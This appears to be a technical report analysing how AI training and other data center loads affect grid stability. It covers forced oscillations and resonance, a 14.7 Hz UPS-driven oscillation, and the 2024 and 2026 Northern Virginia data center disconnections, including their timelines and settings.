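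NERC planned to send FERC an anonymized summary within 30 days of the August 3 deadline, by about September 2. The alert sets rules for protecting confidential information in any public report but does not commit NERC to publishing one. Neither Malik's article, which appeared three days after the deadline, nor the Energy-Storage.news article includes any of the answers.

Even a full set of answers would show only how prepared the grid companies think they are. NERC did not ask them for models or other data this time, partly to reduce their workload, so the answers cannot show whether the share of inadequate models has fallen since the March report.

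## Oscillations caused by AI training and other data center loads

The blackout warning in Bloomberg's article depends on load swings setting off a forced oscillation. A modest load can cause a large oscillation only if its power use swings steadily at close to one of the grid's natural frequencies and the site is somewhere that can excite that natural oscillation.

### Measured load swings

Researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia published power readings from a large training job on Nvidia H100 chips in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025). Each chip's power draw alternated between near its maximum and near its idle level. The time between drops ranges from about a second to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. Most of the variation in the published readings was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or one cycle every five seconds to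 three cycles a second.

Whole sites show the same pattern. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), training causes large steps in a facility's power draw every few seconds. Checkpoints cause steeper drops, and power rises sharply again tens of seconds later.

A NERC task force collected several recordings in *Characteristics and Risks of Emerging Large Loads*, a July 2025 white paper that Eubanks (2025) attached to *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony* in a Missouri utility case. One shows the power draw of a 50 MW block of a 200 MW AI training site at the start of a training run. At its fastest, the draw changed by 1.9 times the reference level per second for about a quarter of a second, or about 24 MW in total if the reference level is the block's 50 MW.

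The clearest recording from the grid side comes from Dominion's territory, where the loss of a transmission line in July 2025 left a single line feeding a group of substations. Operators saw the power on that line swing by 10 to 15 MW, which intermittently set off overload alarms, and suspected that the outage had made the grid unstable. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced the swings to a 100 MW data center whose draw rose and fell every 2.5 seconds. The draw had also swung this way before the outage, which only forced the whole swing onto one line.

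The table compares this site with recordings and estimates from NERC's white paper.

| Site | Change in draw | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MW block of an AI training site | about 24 MW | in a quarter of a second |
| xAI's Colossus, Memphis | 35 to 70 MW or more | within a minute, as training starts and stops |
| 100 MW data center in Dominion's territory | 10 to 15 MW | every 2.5 seconds |
| Unnamed North American data center | about 410 MW | once, over 36 seconds |
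| Cryptocurrency mine | about 25 MW | repeatedly, after a control problem |

The 410 MW drop is by far the largest, but a single drop does not cause resonance. The Dominion site is the best example of a sustained oscillation, though Mishra and colleagues do not say what its computers were doing. A 2.5-second cycle is consistent with AI training.

The swing at the Dominion site was 10 to 15 percent of the site's rating, at most half of the 30 to 40 percent implied by the baseline from Meier and colleagues, which *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) also uses. The swing may have been smaller because the site was running below capacity, or because other work continued while one job paused.

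### Natural modes, damping and resonance

Generators in distant regions, joined by long transmission lines, behave somewhat like weights joined by springs. After a disturbance, the generators in one region speed up slightly while those in another slow down, and then the two groups reverse, so power surges back and forth on the lines between them. Engineers call each such pattern a natural mode, and each has its own frequency.

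Damping makes these oscillations fade. Engineers express it as a damping ratio, usually in percent. At a ratio of 5 percent, each cycle is about 27 percent smaller than the one before. At 3 percent, it is about 17 percent smaller, and at zero the oscillation doesn't fade.

A load that repeats at a mode's natural frequency adds energy in every cycle. The oscillation grows until damping removes energy as fast as the load supplies it. For a simple damped oscillator, the final size is larger than the response to a very slow change of the same load by a factor known as the gain:

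gain = 1 / √((1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²)

Here ζ is the damping ratio as a decimal, and r is the load's frequency divided by the natural frequency. When the two frequencies match, r is 1 and the gain is 1/(2ζ), which is 10 at 5 percent damping and 16.7 at 3 percent.

Suppose a data center's draw swings by 100 MW, and a very slow change of that size would alter the flow between two regions by 10 MW. If the swing instead repeats at the natural frequency, the flow between the regions eventually swings by 100 MW at 5 percent damping and by 167 MW at 3 percent. A small mismatch in frequency removes most of this effect:

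| Frequency of the load | Gain at 5% damping | Gain at 3% damping |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the natural frequency | 10 | 16.7 |
| 10% higher | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% higher | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Twice as high | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The load's swings must also stay synchronized with the grid's oscillation long enough for it to build up. An oscillation in a 0.25 Hz mode takes about 38 seconds (roughly 10 cycles) to reach 95 percent of its full size at 5 percent damping, and about 64 seconds (roughly 16 cycles) at 3 percent.

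The steps in a training run do not all take the same time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models each run with a fixed base frequency and a small random variation in the length of each step. The base frequency depends on the size of the model, the batch of data in each step, the hardware and how the job divides its work. Because no step can finish until the slowest chip does, one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run. Such faults can cut throughput by tens of percent for periods ranging from tens of seconds to hours. A slowdown that large could move a run's power swings into or out of resonance with the grid.

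The simple oscillator model omits much about real grids and training loads. A real grid has many modes, and their damping changes as lines and power plants go in and out of service. Control equipment also reaches limits that the formula does not include. Training loads are not smooth waves, either. A load that jumps between two levels, spending equal time at each, also contains a component at three times its base frequency with a third of the strength. Such a load, repeating every 12 seconds, would therefore push weakly on a mode with a 4-second cycle.

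### Slow oscillations between regions

Oscillations below about 1 Hz usually involve one region's generators swinging against another's. NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) gives the main natural frequencies as 0.16 to 0.33 Hz in the Eastern Interconnection, 0.24 to 0.42 Hz in the Western and 0.6 to 0.75 Hz in Texas. The 0.2 to 3 Hz range that Choukse and colleagues measured overlaps all three.

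The main frequency of a data center's power swings can also move from one range to another. At the Dominion site, it was 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024, 0.4 Hz a year later, and 0.2 Hz for much of the time in between and afterward. The most common of these, 0.2 Hz, is within the natural range of the Eastern Interconnection, which includes the site. A planner who measured the site only in the summer of 2024 would have concluded that the frequency was too high to matter.

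#### The Florida event of January 2019

On January 11, 2019, a bad electrical connection at a Florida power plant set off an oscillation that spread across the entire Eastern Interconnection. The connection carried a voltage measurement to a steam turbine's controls. When it failed, the controls calculated that the generator was producing much less power than the steam was supplying. That normally means a turbine is about to spin too fast, so the controls shut its steam valves. When output fell, the apparent mismatch disappeared and the valves reopened, but then the mismatch returned.

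This cycle took about four seconds (0.25 Hz), and the turbine's output swung by about 200 MW. Power flows as far away as New England swung by about 50 MW. The oscillation continued for 18 minutes, until plant staff shut the turbine down. NERC's white paper says nobody reported outages or damage.

A forced oscillation resonates strongly when its frequency is close to that of a natural mode, the mode is lightly damped, and the source is at a location that participates strongly in the mode. The Florida turbine met the frequency and location conditions, but the mode's damping ratio was 12.9 percent, which gives a gain of only 3.9 in the simple formula. With all else equal, the formula suggests that the swing in New England would have been about 130 MW at 5 percent damping and about 215 MW at 3 percent.

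These figures are only a rough guide, because the event did not follow the formula. At 12.9 percent damping, the oscillation should have reached its full size within about 15 seconds. Instead, for reasons NERC could not explain, it kept growing in parts of the grid even though the swing at the turbine stayed constant. At one 230,000-volt substation, the voltage swing grew from about 4,000 to 8,000 volts.

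Grid operators confirmed the source of the oscillation only several hours after it had stopped. Most had noticed the oscillation quickly, but the hotline between control centers was out of order and few of their tools could locate the source. Meanwhile, some had taken generators off automatic control, and several were considering shutting down large units for safety. Even an oscillation that damages nothing could therefore lead operators to shut down generators that the grid needs.

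#### Whether AI training could have the same effect

By the baseline from Meier and colleagues, a training job would need a site with a peak of about 500 to 670 MW to swing by as much as the Florida turbine did. The swings at Colossus in the white paper were much smaller than the turbine's, but developers are now proposing campuses of 1,000 MW or more. Choukse and colleagues warn that the synchronized part of a large training load could far exceed 200 MW.

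Power swings at separate data centers are unlikely to add up fully, because their jobs aren't synchronized. If ten sites each swung by 100 MW at the same frequency but with unrelated timing, their combined swing would typically be about 316 MW instead of 1,000 MW. Different jobs also usually have different frequencies, so any alignment would be brief. The swings can add up fully when one job runs across several sites, because the job synchronizes them.

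The same load can also have a large effect at one substation and almost none at another. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the research, compares the pattern of a mode across the grid to a vibrating string, which moves a lot at some points and hardly at all at others. The review also notes that replacing conventional generators with wind, solar and batteries generally reduces the damping of these modes, so an oscillation that is harmless today could become more serious.

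The measurements from Dominion's territory are only partly reassuring. Mishra and colleagues found no relevant response at the nearest power plant, a 700 MW gas plant with four turbines, because several lines and transformers shared the swing. They tested this while the site's power was swinging by 10 to 15 MW at 0.4 Hz, which is outside the main range of the Eastern Interconnection's natural frequencies. They did not repeat the test for the periods when it was swinging at 0.2 Hz. A plant's response to a small swing is also weak evidence of the effect of one twenty times as large.

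Evidence that training could excite oscillations over a wide area comes from simulations. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) added simulated AI loads to simplified models of the western grid (179 connection points) and the northeastern grid (140). They found that sustained fluctuations could amplify oscillations both within and between regions. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* finds that the severity depends on damping, the size and frequency of the fluctuations, and the data center's location. It describes earlier work on the subject as scarce. Such studies can identify dangerous combinations of these conditions but cannot show how often they occur on a real grid.

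As of December 2026, there appears to be no published case of AI training causing a wide-area oscillation. Choukse and colleagues write that the dangers "are not theoretical" because several utilities have documented the effects of synchronized computing. They support this only with a 2019 NERC document, which they also cite for the Florida event. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, NERC's May 2026 alert ranks AI training and electric arc furnaces, which melt scrap steel, as the loads most likely to introduce forced oscillations. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) also warns that training can introduce sustained oscillations. Both are expert judgments about what could happen, and the Florida event makes them credible.

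### Subsynchronous oscillations and turbine shafts

Data centers can also cause faster oscillations. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, 2026) distinguishes a low range of 0.1 to 1 Hz from a subsynchronous range of 5 to 59 Hz. Strictly, the slow oscillations are subsynchronous too, but engineers often use the term only for the faster ones. Generators within one plant or in neighboring plants can swing against each other at about 1 to 2.5 Hz, between the two ranges.

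The main danger in the faster range is to turbine shafts. A large steam turbine has several sections on one long shaft, with the generator at the end. The sections can twist against each other at natural frequencies that start at about 7 Hz, according to Choukse and colleagues. When power on the grid pulsates at one of these frequencies, the shaft twists repeatedly, and the metal can fatigue and eventually crack.

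NERC's white paper uses two proposed arc furnaces to show why the frequency of oscillations matters. Oscillations from one furnace matched a natural frequency of a nearby turbine and produced large, persistent twisting forces. Those from the other did not match any of the turbine's natural frequencies and had little effect beyond the first moments. At the Mohave power plant in the 1970s, a related kind of resonance between the turbine and the grid broke generator shafts.

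The power swings of AI training usually repeat too slowly to twist a shaft in this way, but their sudden jumps contain faster components. Consider a 300 MW swing that repeats once a second and takes 50 milliseconds to rise or fall. Its component at 15 Hz would be about 2 percent as large as the main one, or roughly 8 MW from peak to trough. That is small for a grid, but shafts have little damping, so a component close to a shaft's natural frequency could still matter at a plant near the site. Some phases of computing and communication last only milliseconds and could add more power in this range. A utility would have to compare the site's frequencies with the turbine's to know whether there was a danger.

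#### The 14.7 Hz oscillation in Dominion's territory

The best-documented subsynchronous oscillation from a data center had a different cause. One night in June 2022, voltage around a cluster of data centers in Dominion's territory began to oscillate about 14.7 times a second, just after four units at a nearby hydroelectric plant shut down. Staff at three substations noticed flickering. The oscillation lasted about two hours and stopped shortly after a voltage-control device began to absorb reactive power.

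Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2025) worked out the cause from grid recordings because the utility did not know how the data centers had set up their equipment. The oscillation was mainly in reactive power and flowed outward from the data centers. Nearby solar plants were idle for the night and did not contribute. The archived recordings also contained other episodes, some lasting only seconds.

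Before each episode, the recordings showed a weaker oscillation at 10 to 11 Hz, which became visible when brief voltage dips, exactly one second apart, excited it. As conditions on the local grid changed, the damping of this oscillation fell toward zero, and it suddenly gave way to a larger and faster one at about 14.7 Hz. The most likely explanation is that the control system of a UPS became unstable and swung between its built-in limits, which kept the oscillation from growing further. The data center's owner confirmed that the input stages of its UPS units had caused the oscillation.

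This oscillation was an instability, so it did not need a repeating computing load to keep it going. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues call it a forced oscillation in their conclusion, but they distinguish it from one in their analysis. The difference matters because smoothing the chips' power use would not have fixed the UPS controls. The oscillation is also weak evidence of a danger to turbine shafts, because it was mainly in reactive power, while real power is what brakes a turbine.

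Nothing connects the event to AI training. It occurred before 2023, the year the industry first noticed the erratic power use of training systems, according to Uptime Institute. Ordinary data centers also have UPS units. *Dynamic Modeling of Data Center Computing Loads for Power System Studies* (2026) nevertheless fairly describes the event as "rare field evidence" that data centers and the grid can interact to produce visible oscillations.

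#### Other recorded events

The July 2025 white paper describes another event, which it dates to 2023 and places at a large data center in the Midwest. Power electronics at the site disturbed the grid once a second, and each disturbance set off an 11 Hz vibration that soon died away. These details closely match the dips and the 10 to 11 Hz vibration that preceded the 14.7 Hz oscillation. The white paper's source is also a case study of Dominion, which does not serve the Midwest. Both accounts may therefore describe the same group of data centers, so counting them as independent cases would be unsafe.

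The oscillation at the cryptocurrency mine followed an off-site telecommunications failure that disrupted control of its load. When the operator told the mine to reduce demand, its draw fell by 298 MW in 25 seconds. As in Dominion's territory, the oscillation began with a control problem rather than normal fluctuations in computing load.

In May 2025, CIGRE USNC (2025), the US committee of an international association of grid engineers, presented a list that contains only one oscillation from computing loads in Texas and one from a data center in Dominion's territory. The list may be short partly because fast oscillations are hard to record. Dominion's archive kept 30 measurements a second, too few to tell an oscillation at 14.7 Hz from one at 15.3 Hz. Engineers could determine which frequency it was only because a recorder at one of the substations happened to save six minutes of the full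 waveform, which utilities do not usually keep.

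## The 1,500-megawatt disconnection in Virginia, July 2024

On the evening of July 10, 2024, data centers in Dominion's territory dropped about 1,500 MW of load in under 90 seconds, and most of it stayed off the grid for hours. By comparison, the best-recorded load swing in that territory was 10 to 15 MW. The main account of the event is NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, which does not give the location. A Reuters report carried by Carrier Management two months later placed it on Dominion's Ox-Possum line near Fairfax, Virginia.

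### Six dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line. An arrester normally diverts lightning surges into the ground, but this one left a permanent short circuit. Circuit breakers cut the line off after 42 milliseconds. Automatic controls then reconnected the line, but the short circuit remained, so the breakers opened again. The controls tried three times from each end before leaving the line out of service. The first attempts were from both ends at once, and the later ones were about five seconds apart. NERC found that the protective equipment had worked properly.

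Each fault lowered the area's voltage to between 0.25 and 0.40 per unit. The timings below come from NERC's review. The last column counts the dips in the minute up to and including the current dip.

| Dip | What happened on the line | Seconds after the first dip | Duration (milliseconds) | Dips within a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arrester failed | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| 2 | First reconnection, both ends | 0.5 | 66 | 2 |
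| 3 | Second reconnection, end A | 15.9 | 58 | 3 |
| 4 | Second reconnection, end B | 21.3 | 50 | 4 |
| 5 | Third reconnection, end A | 76.2 | 66 | 2 |
| 6 | Third reconnection, end B | 81.7 | 59 | 2 |

The six dips add up to about a third of a second of low voltage. About 1,260 MW left the grid on the third dip and did not return for hours. (NERC's text links this loss to the third attempt to reconnect the line, but its table shows that the third dip was the second attempt at one end.)

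The disconnection left the grid with 1,500 MW too much generation, so frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle back to 60 Hz. Voltage reached 1.07 per unit, and operators switched off capacitor banks to bring it down. Nakamura (2026), of the monitoring company Powerside, reports that in what is evidently the same event, voltage stayed too high for seven minutes while the utility switched off nine banks.

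Carrier Management's article calls this a near miss that could have led to cascading outages, but NERC found that neither frequency nor voltage reached a level that threatened reliability. The frequency reading supports NERC's finding. If frequency started at 60 Hz and rose in proportion to the lost load, a loss of roughly 16,000 MW would have been needed to reach 60.5 Hz, about the level at which generators may begin to disconnect. Voltage was the more immediate problem, since operators had to bring it back within its normal range. Mike Bryson, PJM's senior vice president of operations, told Blunt and Hiller (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *A New Threat to Power Grids*, that such events had caused concern but no emergency. He was worried about a loss of 3,000 or 5,000 MW, and in July 2026 data centers in Virginia dropped about 3,800 MW.

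### How three dips locked the load out

NERC's investigators first had to explain why the load had not come back. A battery UPS normally takes over during a voltage dip and returns the load to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation (Bauer, 2025), credits the explanation to a call with the Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The coalition said that data centers "lock out" after a certain number of disturbances within a certain time.

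According to NERC, a typical setting is three disturbances in one minute. At a site with that setting, the first dip would have put the servers on battery and started the count at one. The second came half a second later, perhaps before the UPS had finished returning the load to the grid, and would have raised the count to two. Voltage then stayed normal for about 15 seconds, long enough for many sites to go back to grid power. The third dip, 15.9 seconds after the first, would have put the servers on battery again and raised the count to three. The controls would then have kept the site on backup power even after the voltage recovered. The batteries would have carried the servers until the generators started, and the site would have stayed on its generators until someone reconnected it by hand.

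Slightly different settings would have delayed or prevented the disconnection. A counter set to four dips in a minute would have kept the load on the grid for only another five seconds. A counter set to five dips in a minute would never have triggered, because no minute contained more than four. A counter set to three dips in 15 seconds would not have triggered either.

The utility could also have avoided the lockout. Its controls at each end of the line waited just over a minute between the second and third attempts, but only 15 to 21 seconds between the first and second. If they had waited just over a minute both times, no minute would have contained more than two dips. The line would have been out of service for roughly 45 seconds longer whenever a fault needed a second attempt. NERC now advises grid companies to consider voltage-sensitive load when they set these delays.

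Neither side had designed its settings with the other's in mind. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) calls this a failure to coordinate two protection schemes and the oldest mistake in that branch of engineering. Shalin Savalia, who wrote the article in a personal capacity, designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services. Savalia wants data centers to stop using such counters and utilities to publish their reconnection sequences so that data center owners can adapt to them.

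Some sites could stay off the grid without a counter. A rotary UPS stores energy in a flywheel instead of a battery and starts a diesel engine as soon as it detects a dip. Operators usually have to transfer the load back to the grid manually, so a site can disconnect on the first dip and stay off. NERC lists rotary units among the main patterns it saw, and they may account for part of the roughly 240 MW of lost load that did not disconnect on the third dip.

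Nakamura had readings from 29 of the roughly 70 data centers affected. Ten stayed on backup power after the third dip, seven switched to it and then returned to the grid, and 12 remained on the grid throughout. The 29 may not represent the rest, and the depth of the dips varied by location, but such different responses to the same six faults suggest that equipment and settings mattered a great deal.

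### The kinds of data center involved

Bauer counts about 60 separate points, at 25 to 30 substations, that each lost 2 to 85 MW of load. The average loss was therefore about 25 MW, far below the 1,000 MW of the campuses that developers now propose for AI. According to Carrier Management, the area has more than 200 data centers, including facilities that serve Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

NERC found that all the lost load came from data centers but did not break it down by type of computing. Some of the sites may have been running AI jobs, but that would not have changed the outcome, because their controls switched them to backup power in response to grid voltage. AI training swings did not cause the event, so it does not support the warning in Bloomberg's article that such swings could lead to blackouts. Bauer mentions AI only as a reason to expect more data centers and therefore larger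 disconnections.

### Why operators choose such sensitive settings

Data center owners gave NERC several reasons for their settings, including the voltage that servers can tolerate. The ITIC curve, which Bauer says the sites' designs follow, allows voltage below 0.70 per unit for only 20 milliseconds. In all six dips, voltage measured on the high-voltage grid stayed below that level for at least 40 milliseconds, so servers with no UPS could have shut down. Cooling equipment is also sensitive to voltage, and the coalition told NERC that it becomes critical after a disturbance. In comments to ERCOT in January 2024, the coalition wrote that voltage outside the proper range could shorten the life of components or damage them "beyond repair".

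Owners also promise their customers nearly continuous service. Microsoft's requirement for the planned West Texas campus, for example, allows about five minutes of downtime a year. If a dip of a twentieth of a second forced the servers to restart, it could use up all of that time, and the site would lose revenue and any unsaved computation. Switching to batteries, by contrast, costs the owner nothing, according to Savalia.

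These are good reasons for a UPS to take over during each dip, but they don't explain why a site should stay off the grid for hours after the voltage recovers. NERC doesn't explain the counter, but a likely reason is that repeated dips suggest worse trouble ahead, and batteries that last only a minute or two leave little time if the grid then fails. On July 10, three more dips did follow within 66 seconds. After the sixth dip, the grid supply was normal, but the sites stayed on their generators because nobody had yet switched them back.

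For a single owner, waiting costs little more than diesel fuel. The owner doesn't pay for the effect on the grid, which was negligible when data centers were few and small. According to Savalia, companies then copied designs from campus to campus, so a setting that was harmless at one site could disconnect dozens of sites from the grid at once.

### Why planners did not expect the loss

The data centers' own controls disconnected all 1,500 MW by moving the load to backup power. The utility's breakers only isolated the faulted line. Equipment at the utility's substations recorded the drop in load but not its cause. Nakamura says monitors on the individual lines feeding the data centers gave the best view of how the data centers behaved. Powerside sells such monitors. NERC's investigators also had to ask the data centers' owners what had happened.

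According to *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads* (Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues, 2026), planners had not looked for such a loss because they assumed in their studies that most load stays connected after a fault. The exceptions were customers on the damaged equipment and some voltage-sensitive machinery. That assumption was reasonable when customers were scattered and used many kinds of equipment, because only some of them would react to any one voltage dip.

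A better load model alone would not have predicted the 1,260 MW loss, because a study that simulates one short circuit cannot raise a counter above one. Even with the correct UPS threshold, the model would have shown battery-backed sites leaving the grid briefly and returning. Planners would have had to simulate at least three faults over 16 seconds, with a model that counted the voltage dips. They would also have needed the counter settings, which the data centers' owners held.

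ERCOT currently advises planners to make a pessimistic assumption when data is missing. According to Savalia, planners who doubt a site's settings should assume that it disconnects if voltage stays below 0.75 per unit for 20 milliseconds, and that it stays disconnected for the rest of the simulation. At the first dip in the Virginia event, this rule would have removed every site that experienced the reported voltage. That overstates the loss, since 12 of Nakamura's 29 sites stayed on, but planners using the rule would have seen the danger.

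### The February 2025 event and a repeat in June

On February 17, 2025, less than six weeks after NERC published its review, data centers in Northern Virginia disconnected again after a tree struck a 230,000-volt line. Dominion puts the loss at 1,800 MW in the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Report on the Evaluation of Cybersecurity* (2025), compared with 1,551 MW in July 2024. PJM puts each loss at about 1,500 MW. Voltage rose at several substations, and operators again switched off capacitor banks, which Dominion describes as a normal procedure rather than an emergency measure.

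The second event showed that an ordinary accident on another line could cause a loss of similar size, so such losses did not depend on an unusual equipment failure. Blunt and Hiller report that about 40 data centers disconnected in February, compared with about 70 the previous July. By these counts, the average loss per data center rose from about 22 MW to between 38 and 45 MW, depending on whether PJM's total or Dominion's is right.

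Dominion describes both events together, saying that some data centers rode through the faults while others went fully offline after several attempts to reconnect the line. That fits the counting explanation, but Dominion gives no timings for the February dips, so nobody can reconstruct the count as they can for July 2024.

Dominion then worked with its customers to change undervoltage settings and event timers. It has also incorporated the lessons into its conditions for connecting large customers, according to Rice's *Utility Perspective of Large Digital Loads*, a summary of a talk by a Dominion engineer.

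On June 19, 2025, another fault occurred on the line that the tree had struck. About 1,300 MW of load at 20 facilities switched to backup power, but all of it returned to the grid within 20 to 90 seconds. Dominion credits the new settings for the quick return. The comparison with 2024 is encouraging, but the Virginia State Corporation Commission does not say how many voltage dips occurred in June. If there were only one or two, a counter set to three would not have kept the sites on backup power even with the old settings.

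The new settings also did not keep the load on the grid during the fault. Generation still exceeded load by 1,300 MW within moments, and reconnecting the load faster does not reduce that first jump in frequency and voltage. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC counted two customer-initiated reductions of more than 1,000 MW at data centers in 2025. These were probably the February and June events, which would mean that NERC counts even a loss of 90 seconds or less as major.

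## The 3,800-megawatt disconnection in Virginia, July 2026

At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, data centers in Northern Virginia began disconnecting from the grid. They dropped about 3,800 MW of load in under two minutes, two and a half times as much as in July 2024 and the largest such loss in PJM's history. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), presented at a meeting on August 6, gives PJM's account. At the same meeting, Dominion presented a second-by-second timeline and called its findings preliminary.

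### Six dips in 81 seconds

The fault was on line 2031, a 230,000-volt line between Dominion's Roundtable and Enterprise substations. The line carries current on three sets of conductors, called phases, each with two parallel cables. One cable pulled out of the metal sleeve that anchored it, and two of the phases short-circuited just outside Roundtable. According to Dominion, the apparent cause was incorrectly tightened bolts on a connection, which made the sleeve overheat. Crews then inspected the line's other bolts, found nothing wrong, and X-rayed the sleeves on the other phases.

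The short circuit drew 28,800 amperes. Circuit breakers disconnected the line in two to three cycles, or 33 to 50 milliseconds, and PJM found no faulty relay or stuck breaker. Automatic controls then tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, as they had in 2024. Each attempt sent current into the short circuit again and lowered the voltage nearby.

| Time | What happened | Seconds after the first fault | Same step in July 2024 (seconds) |
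|---|---|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | Line disconnected, reconnected at once and disconnected again (dips 1 and 2) | 0 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 07:56:10 | Three capacitor banks switched off | 1 | |
| 07:56:25 | Second attempt, Roundtable end (dip 3) | 16 | 15.9 |
| 07:56:30 | Second attempt, Enterprise end (dip 4) | 21 | 21.3 |
| 07:56:33 | Dominion recorded a loss of 2,970 MW | 24 | |
| 07:57:25 | Last attempt, Roundtable end (dip 5) | 76 | 76.2 |
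| 07:57:30 | Last attempt, Enterprise end (dip 6) | 81 | 81.7 |
| 07:57:40 | Dominion recorded a further loss of 1,099 MW, and another capacitor bank switched off | 91 | |
| 07:57:54 to 07:58:14 | Two more capacitor banks switched off | 105 to 125 | |
| 07:59:05 to 07:59:55 | Two reactors switched on | 176 to 226 | |

The intervals between reconnection attempts matched those of July 2024 to within a second. Dominion therefore seems to have kept the same reconnection sequence on this line, although NERC's review had linked most of the 2024 load loss to how that sequence interacted with controls that count voltage dips.

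PJM's power flows suggest that the same thing happened again. When load disappears inside PJM, the surplus power flows out to neighboring grids. Net exports were 2,119 MW at 07:56:15, six seconds after the first two dips, and 5,304 MW half a minute later. Most of the first wave seems to have stayed connected, or reconnected, after the first two dips, then disconnected for longer around the third and fourth. The readings may lag by a few seconds, so they can't show whether the third or fourth dip mattered more.

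Dominion also notes that one data center fed current back into the fault three times. It doesn't explain how, or whether this caused further dips.

### High voltage and the second wave

When 2,970 MW of load disconnected, the voltage in the area rose. Protective equipment at data centers usually has an upper voltage limit as well as a lower one. According to PJM, the high voltage then caused the second wave of data centers to switch to backup power.

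This is a feedback loop, because each site that disconnects raises the voltage for those that remain. The second wave was 37 percent as large as the first. If that ratio had held, a third wave would have removed about 400 MW and the total would have leveled off near 4,700 MW. If each wave had been larger than the last, the losses would have kept growing until few sensitive sites remained. Two waves are too few to establish a ratio, which would also change as operators acted and the most sensitive sites disconnected. Still, the calculation shows that a second wave is worrying not only for the load it removes but also because it could trigger more waves.

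PJM's explanation is plausible but not yet proven. Dominion recorded the second loss 15 seconds after the fifth dip and 10 seconds after the sixth, so the dips may have caused some of those sites to disconnect. Dominion concluded that load disconnected during the reconnection attempts, but it did not separate the two waves. Voltage recordings and protection settings from individual data centers would show whether PJM is right. In July 2024, voltage reached 1.07 per unit, and the published accounts describe no second wave of this kind.

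It is less clear how high voltage rose in 2026. PJM charted voltage at six substations on its 230,000-volt network, on a scale that ends at 244,000 volts, or 1.06 per unit. For nine substations on the 500,000-volt network, which operators normally run somewhat above its nominal voltage, the scale ends at 555,000 volts, or 1.11 per unit. The readings probably peaked at or below these limits. Many of the substations are far from the data centers, so voltage may have been higher at the sites that disconnected.

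Automatic equipment and operators brought the voltage down together. Capacitor banks tripped on high voltage, operators took further action, and in less than four minutes six banks were off and two reactors were on. Generators helped too. Dominion gives the response of one nearby plant as −266 megavars and that of one farther away as −150. (A megavar is a unit of reactive power, and the minus sign means that a generator is absorbing it or supplying less.)

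### Why the published totals differ

At least four figures for the lost load are in circulation. They measure slightly different things.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 3,779 MW | Fall in load across the whole of PJM, from 99,984 MW at 07:55:40 to 96,205 MW at 07:56:45 |
| About 3,800 MW | PJM's rounded total |
| 3,869 MW | Fall in load in Dominion's zone, from 17,448 MW at 07:56 to 13,579 MW at 07:57 |
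| 4,069 MW | Sum of Dominion's two waves, 2,970 and 1,099 MW |

The first and third figures are net changes, so they include changes in other customers' demand during the same minute. Demand across PJM usually rises at that hour on a July morning, which would make the measured loss slightly smaller. A 90 MW difference between the two figures is therefore unsurprising.

The 4,069 MW figure is probably larger because it adds up disconnections without subtracting reconnections. If 200 MW of the first wave had reconnected before the second wave disconnected, the most load offline at any moment would have been about 3,870 MW. PJM's public data offers some support for this. *Обвалена лінія електропередач виявила зростаючу проблему центру обробки даних зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, describes a loss of about 3,100 MW in roughly 30 seconds, a slight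 recovery, and then a further drop.

The timestamps do not match as closely. PJM's load had already fallen by 3,779 MW at 07:56:45, 55 seconds before Dominion recorded the second wave. Some load may have disconnected in the first minute, reconnected, and disconnected again, or Dominion's timestamp may mark when its systems registered the loss rather than when it began. Neither company has reconciled the two times.

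PJM also reported that its area control error reached 3,928 MW. Operators use this error, which is the difference between actual and scheduled exports, adjusted for frequency, to decide how far to correct generation. Because it includes the frequency adjustment and was already −246 MW before the event, the 3,928 MW figure is not a fifth estimate of the lost load. Early reports of "more than 3 gigawatts" came from the first public readings.

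Dominion measured a 22 percent drop in its zone's load in about a minute. The loss equaled about 60 percent of the combined maximum loads of the two main clusters, in Loudoun County (4,248 MW) and Prince William County (2,186 MW). The share of the clusters' running load that disconnected was probably higher, because they do not peak at the same time and may not have been at full load that morning.

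### How much load moves the eastern grid by 0.1 Hz

Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. PJM doesn't state the frequency just before the fault. If it was exactly 60 Hz and 3,779 MW had left by the time of the peak, then:

3,779 MW × (0.1 ÷ 0.092) ≈ 4,100 MW for each 0.1 Hz

Both assumptions matter. Frequency normally varies by 0.01 or 0.02 Hz. PJM also puts the peak at 07:56, before the time Dominion gives for the second wave, so perhaps only the first 2,970 MW had disconnected by then.

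| Frequency before the fault | If 3,779 MW had left by the peak | If 2,970 MW had left by the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 59.98 Hz | 3,400 MW per 0.1 Hz | 2,700 MW per 0.1 Hz |
| 60.00 Hz | 4,100 MW per 0.1 Hz | 3,200 MW per 0.1 Hz |
| 60.02 Hz | 5,200 MW per 0.1 Hz | 4,100 MW per 0.1 Hz |

In the July 2024 event, 1,500 MW was lost and frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz. Again assuming that frequency started at 60 Hz, this gives about 3,200 MW. Most of these cases fall between 3,000 and 5,000 MW.

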